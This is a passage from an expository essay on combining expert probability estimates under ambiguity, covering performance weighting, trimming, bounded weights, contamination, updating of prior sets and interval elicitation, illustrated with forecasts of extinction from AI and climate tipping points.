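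Calleo adds that the score treats seed questions as independent when they often share a cause. If a recession hits ten countries at once, an expert who gave reasonable forecasts for each can miss all ten. In simulations with dependent questions, the usual test rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

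A 2018 study of how much melting ice sheets will add to sea levels, with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, shows how unstable the weights can be. Only eight experts received any weight under any of the 560 ways to choose 13 of the questions for setting the weights. Seven of those eight received anywhere from none of the weight to all of it, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues conclude that such tests support the method in general but not the particular combination it produces in one study.

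If the two groups in the running example were this hard to separate, the estimate could jump between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. The threshold for the $10 billion measure is 1%, so the decision would depend on a few seed questions. A decision maker who accepted every weighting that the 560 choices produced for the ice sheets would again have a set at least as wide as the convex hull of those seven experts' distributions.

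### Trimming the extremes

Trimming needs no seed questions. The analyst discards a fixed share of the estimates at each end and uses the rest. Suppose ten experts give these probabilities of a catastrophe: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 20%. The table shows the effect of dropping the lowest and highest estimates.

| | All ten estimates | After trimming |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.75% | 0.75% |
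| Average | 2.86% | 1.06% |
| Upper probability | 20% | 3% |

The average falls by 1.8 percentage points and the upper probability by 17. In the running example, the most a maxmin decision maker would pay for the measure drops from $200 billion to $30 billion, while the amount for someone who uses the average drops from $28.6 billion to $10.6 billion.

Trimming has a reasonable statistical justification when the goal is a single estimate. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that experts' best guesses miss by enormous amounts often enough that averaging more of them may not bring the result any closer to a stable value. The problem with trimming a set of priors is that it removes experts for their answers, whereas Cooke's cutoff removes them for their performance on other questions. The expert at 20% may be careless or may be the only one who has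 understood the danger, and trimming cannot distinguish these cases.

The share of forecasts to discard also needs a justification, because it largely determines the upper bound. In the 2022 tournament, dropping the top and bottom 5% of forecasts of extinction from AI would still leave an upper probability of about 37%, and a larger cut would lower it further.

### Keeping a range of weights

Limits on the weights are less drastic, since every expert stays in the calculation. Let w be the AI experts' weight and 1 − w the superforecasters'. The pooled probability of extinction from AI is

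0.38% × (1 − w) + 3% × w.

If w can be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, the pooled probability runs from 1.04% to 2.35%, compared with 0.38% to 3% with no limits. The most that a maxmin decision maker would pay for the measure falls from $30 billion to $23.5 billion. At a price of $10 billion, the rise in the lower probability matters more. Without limits, Bewley's rule allows the decision maker to stay with the status quo, because the measure isn't worth its cost at 0.38%. With the limits, every admissible probability exceeds 1%, so Bewley's rule and maxmin both favour buying. But if w could fall even to 0.2, the lower probability would be 0.90% and the two rules would differ again.

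Athanassoglou, Bosetti and de Maere d'Aertrycke (2012), in *Ambiguous Aggregation of Expert Opinions*, offer a systematic way to set such limits. They start from equal weights, 1/N for each of N experts, and admit every weighting that satisfies

(w₁ − 1/N)² + … + (w_N − 1/N)² ≤ b.

At b = 0 only equal weights are allowed, and at b = (N − 1)/N any weighting is. The most weight that one expert can receive is

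1/N + √(b(N − 1)/N),

up to a maximum of 1. With two groups, b = 0.125 gives the range from 0.25 to 0.75 used above. With the ten experts in the trimming example, b = 0.1 lets one person have at most 40% of the weight. The upper probability is then about 8.6%, between the 3% that trimming leaves and the full 20%. The expert at 20% still raises the bound but no longer sets it alone.

Athanassoglou and colleagues applied the method to European Union spending on solar energy research, then about $165 million every five years. Fourteen experts gave usable forecasts of the cost of solar power in 2030 if spending stayed the same, rose by 50% or doubled. An economic model converted each forecast into a net benefit. The table gives the results in billions of dollars. The worst case puts all the weight on the least favourable expert, and the best case puts it all on the most favourable one.

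| Spending on solar research | Equal weights | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.4 | −3.7 | 22.7 |
| Up by 50% | 7.8 | −5.5 | 33.3 |
| Doubled | about 20 | −7.4 | 70.9 |

The decision maker values each option by alpha-maxmin, where α is the weight on the worst case. Doubling the budget was best for nearly every combination of b and α, and raising it by 50% was never best. Keeping the budget unchanged was best only for someone who was willing to ignore most of the experts and cared almost exclusively about the worst case. Even with no limits on the weights, the figures in the table imply that the unchanged budget beats the doubled one only if α exceeds about 0.93.

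Caution favours spending less here, because in the worst case the research fails and the money is wasted, whereas in the running example it favours spending more. In both cases, the choice of b matters only near the value at which the decision changes, so the analyst can report that value instead of defending a particular b. The method doesn't determine how large b should be, and it starts from equal weights, which depend on whether the analyst counts people or groups. Track records could in principle determine both b and the starting weights.

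### Do short-run records bear on extinction?

Nobody has a track record on extinction, so any seed questions have to be about something else. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that tracking accuracy can substantially improve short-term forecasts, but describes extending this to distant events as an open problem.

Low probabilities make the problem worse. If one forecaster gives each of a series of independent dangers a probability of 0.38% and another gives each 3%, every danger that passes without incident favours the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.027. It would take 113 of them to favour that forecaster by 20 to 1. A single disaster would favour the second by about 8 to 1.

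The best evidence so far comes from the 2022 tournament, where 38 of the 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (September 2025) reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual. These results support building the set from group medians, as the earlier discussion of panels suggested, more than choosing one group over another.

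The groups did differ on AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the eventual results of three tests of language models and of the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
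| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An earlier experiment had a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin in a set of AI forecasts that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised.

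How far this should shift the weights depends partly on whether the four outcomes are independent. Suppose a decision maker starts with equal trust in the two groups and updates by Bayes' theorem. If the outcomes are independent, they multiply the odds in favour of the experts by about 65, so the experts get 98% of the weight and the pooled probability of extinction from AI is almost 3%. But all four may reflect one surprise, that AI improved faster than expected. If together they count as a single typical observation, the odds rise by a factor of 2.8, the experts get 74% of the weight, and the pooled probability is 2.3%. Equal weights, which the overall record suggests, give 1.7%. Calleo's problem of dependent seed questions applies here too, and it leaves a wide range of weights open.

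It is also unclear whether the AI questions are the right ones to use, because someone can be right about how fast AI improves and still be wrong about whether it will kill everyone. When tournament participants assumed that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070, the experts' median for extinction was still six times the superforecasters'. The experts were also less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, the experts' median was 0.60 million tonnes a year, the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts predicted faster change in both fields, which made them more accurate than the superforecasters only on AI. Neither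 result shows whether expecting faster or slower change leads to better forecasts of extinction.

Individual participants' short-run accuracy did not correlate significantly with their estimates of long-run risk. With at most 169 people, a weak correlation could have gone undetected, but there was certainly no strong one. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple algorithm that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't occur. Applied to human extinction, that algorithm would always predict survival, so it would have an excellent track record until extinction happened.

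More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

### Forecasting the forecasters

Accuracy at predicting other people's forecasts could substitute for a track record, because organisers can measure it immediately. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (*Reciprocal Scoring*, 2021) randomly assigned some forecasters to predict others' forecasts and some to predict real outcomes. On questions whose answers later became known, the two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group.

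The Forecasting Research Institute reported that, in its 2022 tournament, the people who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives this as one of three reasons to trust the superforecasters' estimates over the domain experts'.

The pattern could arise even if no one had more insight than anyone else. Suppose everyone assumes others agree with them. In a group whose median is 1%, someone who believes 1% will predict the median perfectly, and someone who believes 30% will miss it badly. At the 2026 summit on existential security, the median was 25%, so the same assumption would have made the person at 30% look skilled and the person at 1% look unskilled. The finding that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts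 fits this explanation, but it also fits the view that they were biased toward pessimism.

The method's developers, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, also advise treating such measures "warily" in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). They see them as imperfect stand-ins for accuracy that should be trusted only if they reduce noise or bias or help predict real events. The link with lower estimates may also not hold generally. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts on the prospect of AI systems with experiences of their own, respondents' skill at predicting colleagues' answers was largely unrelated to their own beliefs. Four of about 50 correlations were significant before correcting for the number of tests, and none were afterwards.

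*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* also cites a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, in which experts' forecasts implied 2.75 biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. According to the paper, events fit the lower forecasts better. But if attacks are independent and the true expected number was 2.75, there was still about a 6% chance of a decade with none. Other evidence favours higher estimates. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that several forecasters with outstanding recent results, including the group Samotsvety and the Metaculus community, put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster did. The commenter acknowledged that the sample was tiny and that a shared community might explain the pattern.

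## Should the set reach beyond what any expert said?

Every set so far stays within the range of the experts' own distributions. There are three reasons to go further. All the experts may be making the same mistake, the panel may lack people whose views matter, and a decision maker who chooses in stages may need extra priors to stay consistent.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated probability holds only if the calculation is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

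P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A risk report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument has no serious flaw. Suppose the reported figure is one in a billion, the chance of a serious flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand. The overall probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

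Serious flaws are not that rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, put the risk of a planet-destroying particle below two in a billion per year. The analysis needed about 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake.

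The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would be left to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in the argument does not necessarily mean the danger is larger.

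Ord and colleagues calculated how unlikely a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider had to be to keep the expected death toll under 1,000. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability had to be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody could assert a figure that low without a further argument. Independent arguments help, because all of them would have to fail, and the collider's safety report offered several lines of defence against black holes.

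This correction matters most for tiny probabilities. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the reasoning behind an estimate is unsound and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is. An estimate of 3% rises only to 3.07%, but the superforecasters' 0.0018% for extinction from natural pathogens rises to about 0.10%, more than fifty times the original figure. Unlike a calculation, a careful forecast already includes some allowance for being wrong. Correcting the forecast again would count that doubt twice, unless there is reason to think the forecasters allowed too little for it.

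### Missing experts

If a panel of n people is a random sample and no two answers are equal, the next person recruited has a 1/(n + 1) chance of giving a higher answer than anyone on the panel. That is about 8% for the twelve biological specialists in the 2022 tournament and 3% for a panel of 30. The real chance may be larger, since Karger thought people at both extremes had stayed away.

Even so, the set need not cover every answer an absent expert might have given. A decision maker who uses group medians to stop one person from setting the bound should not let a hypothetical person set it. Recruiting the missing specialists is better than guessing their views, though it can't correct an error that the whole field shares.

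### Choices made over time

Enlarging the set can also prevent a decision maker from regretting today's choice whatever they learn tomorrow. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, consider someone who follows the experts when they agree on a policy and otherwise uses maxmin. In their example, the experts give low climate sensitivity (little warming for a given rise in carbon dioxide) a probability of one third, but don't know how the other two thirds divides between medium and high. Policy F pays off if sensitivity is low or high, and policy G pays off if it is medium or high.

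In the worst case, F has a one-third chance of paying off, while G always has a two-thirds chance, so maxmin selects G. Suppose research will show whether sensitivity is high. If sensitivity is high, both policies pay off. If it is not, the probability of low sensitivity could be anything from one third to one, so F's worst case is still one third but G's is zero. The decision maker therefore chooses G today while knowing that F will look at least as good as G whatever the research shows.

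The remedy is to add priors that combine one expert's view of what the research will find with other experts' views of what would follow. If the possible findings are E₁ to Eₙ, the enlarged set contains every distribution

Q = P₀(E₁) × P₁(· | E₁) + … + P₀(Eₙ) × Pₙ(· | Eₙ),

where P₀ to Pₙ can be any priors in the original set. A set that already contains all these combinations is called rectangular. Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, prove that maxmin choices remain consistent over time exactly when the set is rectangular and the decision maker updates each prior by Bayes' rule. Bastianello and colleagues show that, under their axioms, making the unanimity rule consistent requires adding precisely these combinations.

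The rectangular set can extend well beyond the experts' own estimates. Suppose a sceptic gives a clear warning sign a probability of 40%, and catastrophe 0.8% after a warning and 0.1% without one, which makes 0.38% overall. A more worried expert gives the warning only 10%, but catastrophe 21% after it and 1% without it, which makes 3%. The rectangular set also includes totals that neither expert believes. Combining the sceptic's 40% with the worried expert's 21% and 1% makes 9%, and combining the worried expert's 10% with the sceptic's 0.8% and 0.1% makes 0.17%.

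In the climate example, the enlarged set lets the probability of low sensitivity range from one ninth to one, although every expert put it at one third. Maxmin then chooses F from the start, which is consistent but disregards the one probability the experts knew. Epstein and Schneider concede that consistency is problematic in a similar version of Ellsberg's urn. They also distinguish the probabilities a person considers possible from the larger set that represents the person's choices.

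Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, object that once the set is enlarged, the worst case may be a prior the decision maker finds implausible. They cite the statistician Irving Good, who thought a worst-case rule reasonable only if its least favourable prior is reasonable. If the set is meant to summarise evidence, the added priors fail Good's test.

A decision maker could instead make a plan and keep to it. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, trace the inconsistency to two games against an opponent who picks the prior. The opponent picks before the information arrives in the first game and afterwards in the second. The first game seems closer to existential risk, since the right prior doesn't depend on what a government learns. It supports keeping to the original plan without enlarging the set.

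### Contamination

Contamination allows directly for the possibility that the experts are all wrong. For each prior P in the set, the decision maker admits every mixture

(1 − e) × P + e × Q,

where Q can be any distribution at all and e is the rate of contamination. Peter Huber proposed the model in 1964, according to *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (2024). It matches the formula of Ord and colleagues if e is the chance that the reasoning is unsound and nobody knows how likely a catastrophe would then be.

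The lower probability becomes (1 − e) × p_min and the upper probability becomes (1 − e) × p_max + e. The table applies these formulas to the range from 0.38% to 3%, using the measure from the running example.

| Contamination rate e | Lower probability | Upper probability | Most a maxmin decision maker would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38% | 3% | $30 billion |
| 0.1% | 0.38% | 3.10% | $31 billion |
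| 1% | 0.38% | 3.97% | $39.7 billion |
| 5% | 0.36% | 7.85% | $78.5 billion |
| 20% | 0.30% | 22.4% | $224 billion |

When e is 5%, it accounts for most of the upper probability. Even if every expert answered zero, the upper probability would be 5%, and a maxmin decision-maker would pay up to $50 billion. The general formula in *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) allows a milder version that restricts Q. If no admissible Q assigns catastrophe a probability above 20%, the upper probability falls from 7.85% to 3.85%.

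These payments assume that the measure works even if the experts are wrong about everything else. If Q can also include theories in which the measure fails, catastrophe happens under the worst theory with or without the measure. The e term then cancels out of the comparison, and the most worth paying is (1 − e) × $30 billion, or $28.5 billion at 5%. Contamination therefore raises spending under maxmin only if the decision maker trusts the measure more than the forecasts. Ord and colleagues answer a related worry, that their argument would forbid even dropping a pencil, by noting that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world.

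### Divergence balls

A divergence ball contains every distribution within a chosen distance, the radius, of a reference distribution. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent use such sets for decision makers who suspect that their model is only an approximation. They usually measure distance by relative entropy. For a single event with reference probability p, the distance to another probability q is

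q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

If the reference is the plain average of the two medians, 1.7%, a radius of 0.01 includes probabilities from about 0.24% to 3.8%, and a radius of 0.05 includes those from zero to about 7%.

A relative-entropy ball protects poorly against a blind spot that the experts share. *Measuring Model Risk* (2013) notes that every distribution in the ball gives zero probability to any event that has zero probability under the reference distribution. If an unforeseen kind of catastrophe is such an event, enlarging the ball doesn't help. A contamination set, however, can include distributions that give the catastrophe positive probability. Relative entropy also works badly when the reference has heavy tails, so that extreme losses are relatively likely. *What's in a ball?* (2015) finds it inadequate even for moderately heavy-tailed models, such as the lognormal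 distribution.

### What could justify the size?

Data can help to set the radius where they exist. *Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading* (2026) calls the radius the only input that the data do not fix, and considers three rules for choosing it in financial markets. In the simplest case, one rule sets the radius at 3.84/(2N), where N is the number of observations and 3.84 is the critical value for a test at the 5% level. By that rule, a radius of 0.01 corresponds to about 190 observations, but there is no such sample for human extinction.

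Error rates in science are the nearest thing to evidence about e. The estimates based on retractions range from 0.1% to 1%, which Ord and colleagues regard as a minimum because many flawed papers would never be retracted. They also cite a study that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, mostly from rounding and transcription. Few such errors would overturn a paper's conclusion. Choosing 5% is therefore a judgment rather than an estimate, since none of these rates measures how often a whole field misjudges a catastrophe.

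Knowing where the decision changes is often enough. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, recommend varying the parameters that control the fear of error and inspecting the resulting worst-case distributions. If the measure cost $50 billion, its threshold would be 5%, and the upper probability would reach that when e is about 2.1%. The decision maker then only has to judge whether the chance of a shared, fundamental error exceeds 2.1%.

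### How a set learns from evidence

The usual way to update a set is to apply Bayes' rule to each prior separately and keep all the results. Suppose new evidence is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. Each prior's odds triple, so the range moves from 0.38%–3% to about 1.1%–8.5%. With 5% contamination, the upper probability rises from 7.85% to about 20%.

A wider set also requires stronger evidence against a catastrophe to bring its upper probability down to the 1% threshold. Lowering it from 3% takes evidence that is about 3.1 times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. Lowering it from 7.85% takes evidence that is 8.4 times as likely.

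No finite likelihood ratio can narrow a vacuous set, which contains every probability from zero to one. Updating leaves priors of zero and one unchanged, and there are always other priors close enough to either end to stay near it. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, conclude that it is impossible to learn by updating this way without prior information, however strong the data. A decision maker who includes every probability out of caution would therefore pay the same for protection after a century of reassuring research as before it.

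Evidence can even widen a set, an effect called dilation. Grünwald and Halpern recount an example from the statistician Peter Walley in which someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in any way. Before the tosses, the second has a 50% chance of heads. Once the first result is known, that chance could be anything from 0% to 100%, because the tosses might be certain to match or certain to differ. They consider such dilation quite reasonable, since the first result affects the chances for the second in a way nobody understands. But dilation causes a problem for maxmin, because someone following that rule may then reject the plan they chose before the toss.

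Unrestricted contamination makes dilation hard to avoid. Suppose a study has ten equally likely results, and every expert considers them irrelevant to the catastrophe. For each result, Q can include a theory under which both that result and the catastrophe are certain. The upper probability of catastrophe then rises from 7.85% to about 36% whichever result occurs, according to the formula in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015). The decision maker can prevent this by contaminating only the probability of catastrophe and keeping the experts' views about how evidence bears on it.

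Another remedy is to discard priors that predicted the data badly. Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, keep a prior only if the probability it gave to the observed data is at least a fixed fraction of the probability the best prior gave. They repeat the test as data arrive, so a discarded prior can return. If the fraction is one tenth, then after evidence 20 times as likely without a coming catastrophe as with one, even the vacuous set shrinks to a range from zero to about 47%.

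The choice of fraction matters as much as the choice of e. A cutoff of one tenth would remove the superforecasters' prior if the tournament's four AI results favour the experts by a factor of 65, but keep it if the factor is 2.8. Pruning can also remove too many priors. Heyen (2014) shows that a supposedly ambiguity-averse person can end up preferring a bet on an ambiguous urn to the same bet on an urn with known odds, because pruning has removed the priors that made the ambiguous urn look bad.

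## Can experts state lower and upper probabilities themselves?

An analyst who widens a set by contamination has to choose how far to widen it. The analyst could instead ask each expert for a lower and an upper probability. But experts can interpret the request differently, and it is hard to design a payment that rewards an honest range.

### What an interval could mean

Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, use the statistician Peter Walley's definition of lower and upper probabilities. As with the two meteorologists' rain ticket, the lower probability is the most an expert would pay for a ticket worth one dollar if the event happens, and the upper probability is the least they would sell it for. An expert who refuses to trade at any price between zero and one dollar has a vacuous set.

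An expert might instead report the range of opinions a well-informed person could reasonably hold, or put a confidence interval around a best guess. The same expert can give very different answers under these readings. Suppose an expert knows of five analyses that estimate the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 20%. The expert thinks all five are reasonable and gives them weights of 5%, 20%, 40%, 30% and 5%, but suspects that the 20% estimate could deserve any weight from zero to 10%, with the other weights adjusted in proportion. The last column of the table applies maxmin to the measure in the running example.

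| Reading | Interval | Most a maxmin decision maker would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Range of reasonable opinions | 0.1% to 20% | $200 billion |
| 90% confidence interval | 1% to 3% | $30 billion |
| Buying and selling prices | 2.0% to 3.8% | $38 billion |

If the expert fully trusted the original weights, the buying and selling prices would both be 2.9 cents, the weighted average, while the confidence interval would still run from 1% to 3%. Kriegler and colleagues point out that an expected-utility maximiser with a probability distribution over probabilities bets according to the distribution's average alone. An expert can therefore give a wide confidence interval and still have a single credence.

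Betting prices can also reflect fear that the other party knows more. *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes a bookmaker who must quote prices to a gambler who already knows the answer. The safe course is to buy only at zero and sell only at a dollar, which makes the bookmaker look completely ignorant.

### Ways to ask

In a common four-step questionnaire format, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the interval contains the truth. The analyst rescales everyone's interval to the same confidence level, usually by stretching each side in proportion. Suppose an expert answers 0.5%, 5% and 2%, with 60% confidence. For a 90% interval, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 1.5. The upper end becomes 2% + 1.5 × 3% = 6.5%, but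 the lower end becomes 2% − 1.5 × 1.5% = −0.25%, which the analyst has to replace with zero. The format suits quantities that someone can later measure, such as the size of an animal population. Nobody can measure the true probability of extinction, so it is unclear what the expert is 60% confident about.

Another approach is to let people choose between a number and a range. *Precise or imprecise probabilities* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2022) did this in the 2016 round of a large American survey of older people. Respondents first gave their percentage chance of developing dementia late in life. They then said whether the figure was exact or rounded, and those who had rounded it could replace it with an exact number or a range. Nearly half had imprecise probabilities. The first answers tended to overstate small probabilities and understate large ones compared with the second answers,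 so an expert who quickly writes 1% for extinction may mean something lower. Far fewer respondents were imprecise about needing long-term care when they imagined knowing whether they would have dementia.

*Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill, 2026) infers the interval from choices between bets. The usual method of this kind finds an urn with known contents that a person considers as good a bet as the event. But under alpha-maxmin, as noted earlier, the same choices can fit different intervals. If a person treats a bet on an event like a 66% chance of winning, and a bet against it like a 26% chance, the interval could be 50% to 90% with α = 0.6 or 65% to 75% with α = 0.9.

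Abdellaoui and colleagues use urns whose contents are only partly known. At least a share r of the balls are red, at least a share b are blue, and the rest could be either. The experimenter looks for the urn that makes the person indifferent between betting on the event and betting on red, and also between betting against the event and betting on blue. The person's probability interval for the event runs from r to 1 − b. If that urn has at least 50 red balls and at least 10 blue balls out of 100, the interval is 50% to 90%.

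To see why this works, let x be the difference between r and the person's lower probability, and y the difference between 1 − b and the upper one. Under alpha-maxmin, the two indifferences imply

αx + (1 − α)y = 0 and αy + (1 − α)x = 0.

Adding the equations gives x + y = 0, and substituting −x for y in the first gives (2α − 1)x = 0. Both differences are therefore zero unless α is one half, whatever the person's attitude to ambiguity.

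In three experiments, 233 students made up to 12 rounds of choices to narrow down the urn, then confirmed or corrected the result with sliders. One randomly selected choice counted for real money. In one experiment, 101 students considered bags of green and yellow chips after learning the results of 4, 20 or 100 earlier draws. They stated their intervals directly for some bags and revealed them through choices for others. The table gives the median width of the intervals in percentage points.

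| Earlier draws | Half green, from choices | Half green, stated | Quarter green, from choices | Quarter green, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 50 | 48 | 50 |
| 20 | 48 | 50 | 33 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 27 |

The intervals from choices shrank steadily as the evidence grew, but five of the six median widths for stated intervals were 50 points. Abdellaoui and colleagues conclude that stated intervals are good enough for averages in large surveys but may exaggerate imprecision where information is plentiful. This exaggeration should matter less for extinction, where information is scarce. However, the correlation between a student's average width under the two methods was only 0.23, which is worrying for a small panel, where a few people's answers determine the range.

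The choice method is also too coarse for rare catastrophes. The rounds of choices located an interval only to within about 15 percentage points, and the sliders moved in steps of one ball in a hundred. The urn would need thousands of balls to represent a lower probability of 0.38%.

### The tipping-point study

Kriegler and colleagues asked climate scientists for probability intervals on a problem that, like existential risk, has huge stakes and little data. Between October 2005 and April 2006, 52 scientists took part, and 43 of them gave probabilities. The main results cover five events: a drastic weakening of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the loss of the Greenland ice sheet, the disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet, the dieback of at least half of the Amazon rainforest, and a shift to more persistent El Niño conditions. Each scientist chose which events to assess, and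 each event received between 10 and 16 sets of intervals.

The scientists estimated the probability of triggering each event for three levels of warming up to 2200. Triggering meant that the change would have begun or become inevitable. They first said whether the event was more likely to happen than not, then ruled out verbal labels that did not fit their beliefs, and finally gave conservative lower and upper bounds. The software checked the answers for consistency, and the scientists could revise them after seeing the compiled results.

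A third of the intervals were at least 0.5 wide. With warming of less than 2°C above the 2000 level, 71% of the lower probabilities were zero, compared with only 10% with warming of more than 4°C. In the warmer case, most scientists gave every event a lower probability of about 10% or more, and for the Greenland and Amazon events, most gave about 50% or more.

To combine the intervals, Kriegler and colleagues averaged the lower ends and the upper ends separately, using only the scientists who had given themselves the highest expertise rating for the event. They doubted that equal weights were justified, so they also let each person's weight vary from zero to twice an equal share. The lowest possible average then comes from giving all the weight to the half of the group with the lowest answers, and the highest comes from giving it all to the half with the highest answers.

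Separate intervals for the five events are not enough to build a joint set of probabilities, so the scientists also gave lower and upper bounds on how much one event would raise or reduce the probability of another. For each pair of events, Kriegler and colleagues took the union of the answers from scientists who agreed with the majority about the direction of the effect. The table shows the resulting lower bounds on the probability of triggering at least one of the five events.

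| Warming above the 2000 level | Equal weights | Weights varying by up to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2°C | 10% | 0% |
| 2–4°C | 36% | 16% |
| More than 4°C | 69% | 56% |

The upper bounds were close to 100% in every case but one, where it was 86%, so a maxmin decision maker would have learned almost nothing from the combined result. The result was much more useful under Bewley's rule, because if warming reached 2–4°C, any measure worth its cost at a probability of 16% would be better than the status quo under every prior in the set. For extinction, experts would probably put many lower bounds at or near zero, as they did for low warming, and Bewley's rule would then seldom justify action.

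Kriegler and colleagues acknowledge that the experts who volunteered may have been unusually worried, and that asking about a specific disaster can make it seem more likely. They argue that intervals reduce the second bias, because a doubtful expert can express concern with a positive upper probability and doubt with a lower probability of zero. This doesn't help under maxmin, which uses only the upper probability. The width of the intervals may also overstate the experts' ambiguity, since each level of warming covered a range of possible temperature paths.

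### Can payment reward an honest interval?

Paying forecasters for accuracy can give them a reason to report a single credence honestly. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who reports a probability q loses (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. Forecasters minimize their expected loss only by reporting their real credence, which makes the score strictly proper. But in 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no scoring rule for lower and upper probabilities can be strictly proper if its scores are real numbers and vary continuously with the report. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler used a slightly more general form of this theorem in their argument against Joyce.

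Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove a related result in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*. No scoring rule can guarantee that an honest report scores at least as well as any other under every probability in the expert's range, and better under at least one. Suppose one expert has a credence of exactly 3% and another rules nothing out. The second expert's honest report, "0 to 100%", must score at least as well as "3%" under every probability, including 3%. But "3%" must score strictly better under a probability of 3%, or the first expert has no reason to report it. If an honest report only has to score at least as well as any other, the rule must give every report the same score, so experts have no incentive to be honest.

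A maxmin expert, who chooses the report with the lowest worst-case expected loss, may not reveal an interval even when the score is proper for single credences. Schervish and colleagues show that the Brier score leads such an expert to report 50% if it lies within their range, and otherwise whichever end is closer to 50%. An expert with a range of 0.1% to 5% therefore reports 5%, because the worst-case expected loss of that report is 0.0475, compared with 0.0491 for a report of 1%. An analyst who mistook that 5% for a best guess and built a range around it would count the expert's caution twice.

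Singh and colleagues get around their result with a lottery. In a simple version, the decision maker receives the expert's interval, draws a random weight, uses it to average the two ends, and acts on the resulting probability. The expert gets a share of the decision's benefit. If the decision maker announced equal weights in advance, "1% to 5%" and "2% to 4%" would earn the same, because both average 3%. With a random weight, misstating either end risks a worse decision and lower pay. However, the scheme assumes that experts value their pay using the same weights as the decision maker, which a maxmin expert would not do. According to Singh and colleagues, an earlier rule from *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2024) uses only the worst case, and under it experts never do worse by being honest but can sometimes do just as well by misreporting.

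Abdellaoui and colleagues avoid the theorem by paying participants for their choices between bets instead of scoring the interval they report. Honest answers are guaranteed to be best only when each choice is considered on its own. The reported interval also determines which choices can count towards payment, so a calculating participant would do better to report 0%, 100% or the whole range. Only one of the 233 students did this for more than half of the events. None of these schemes can pay anyone after human extinction, so they can be tested only on other questions.

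### When the question changes the answer

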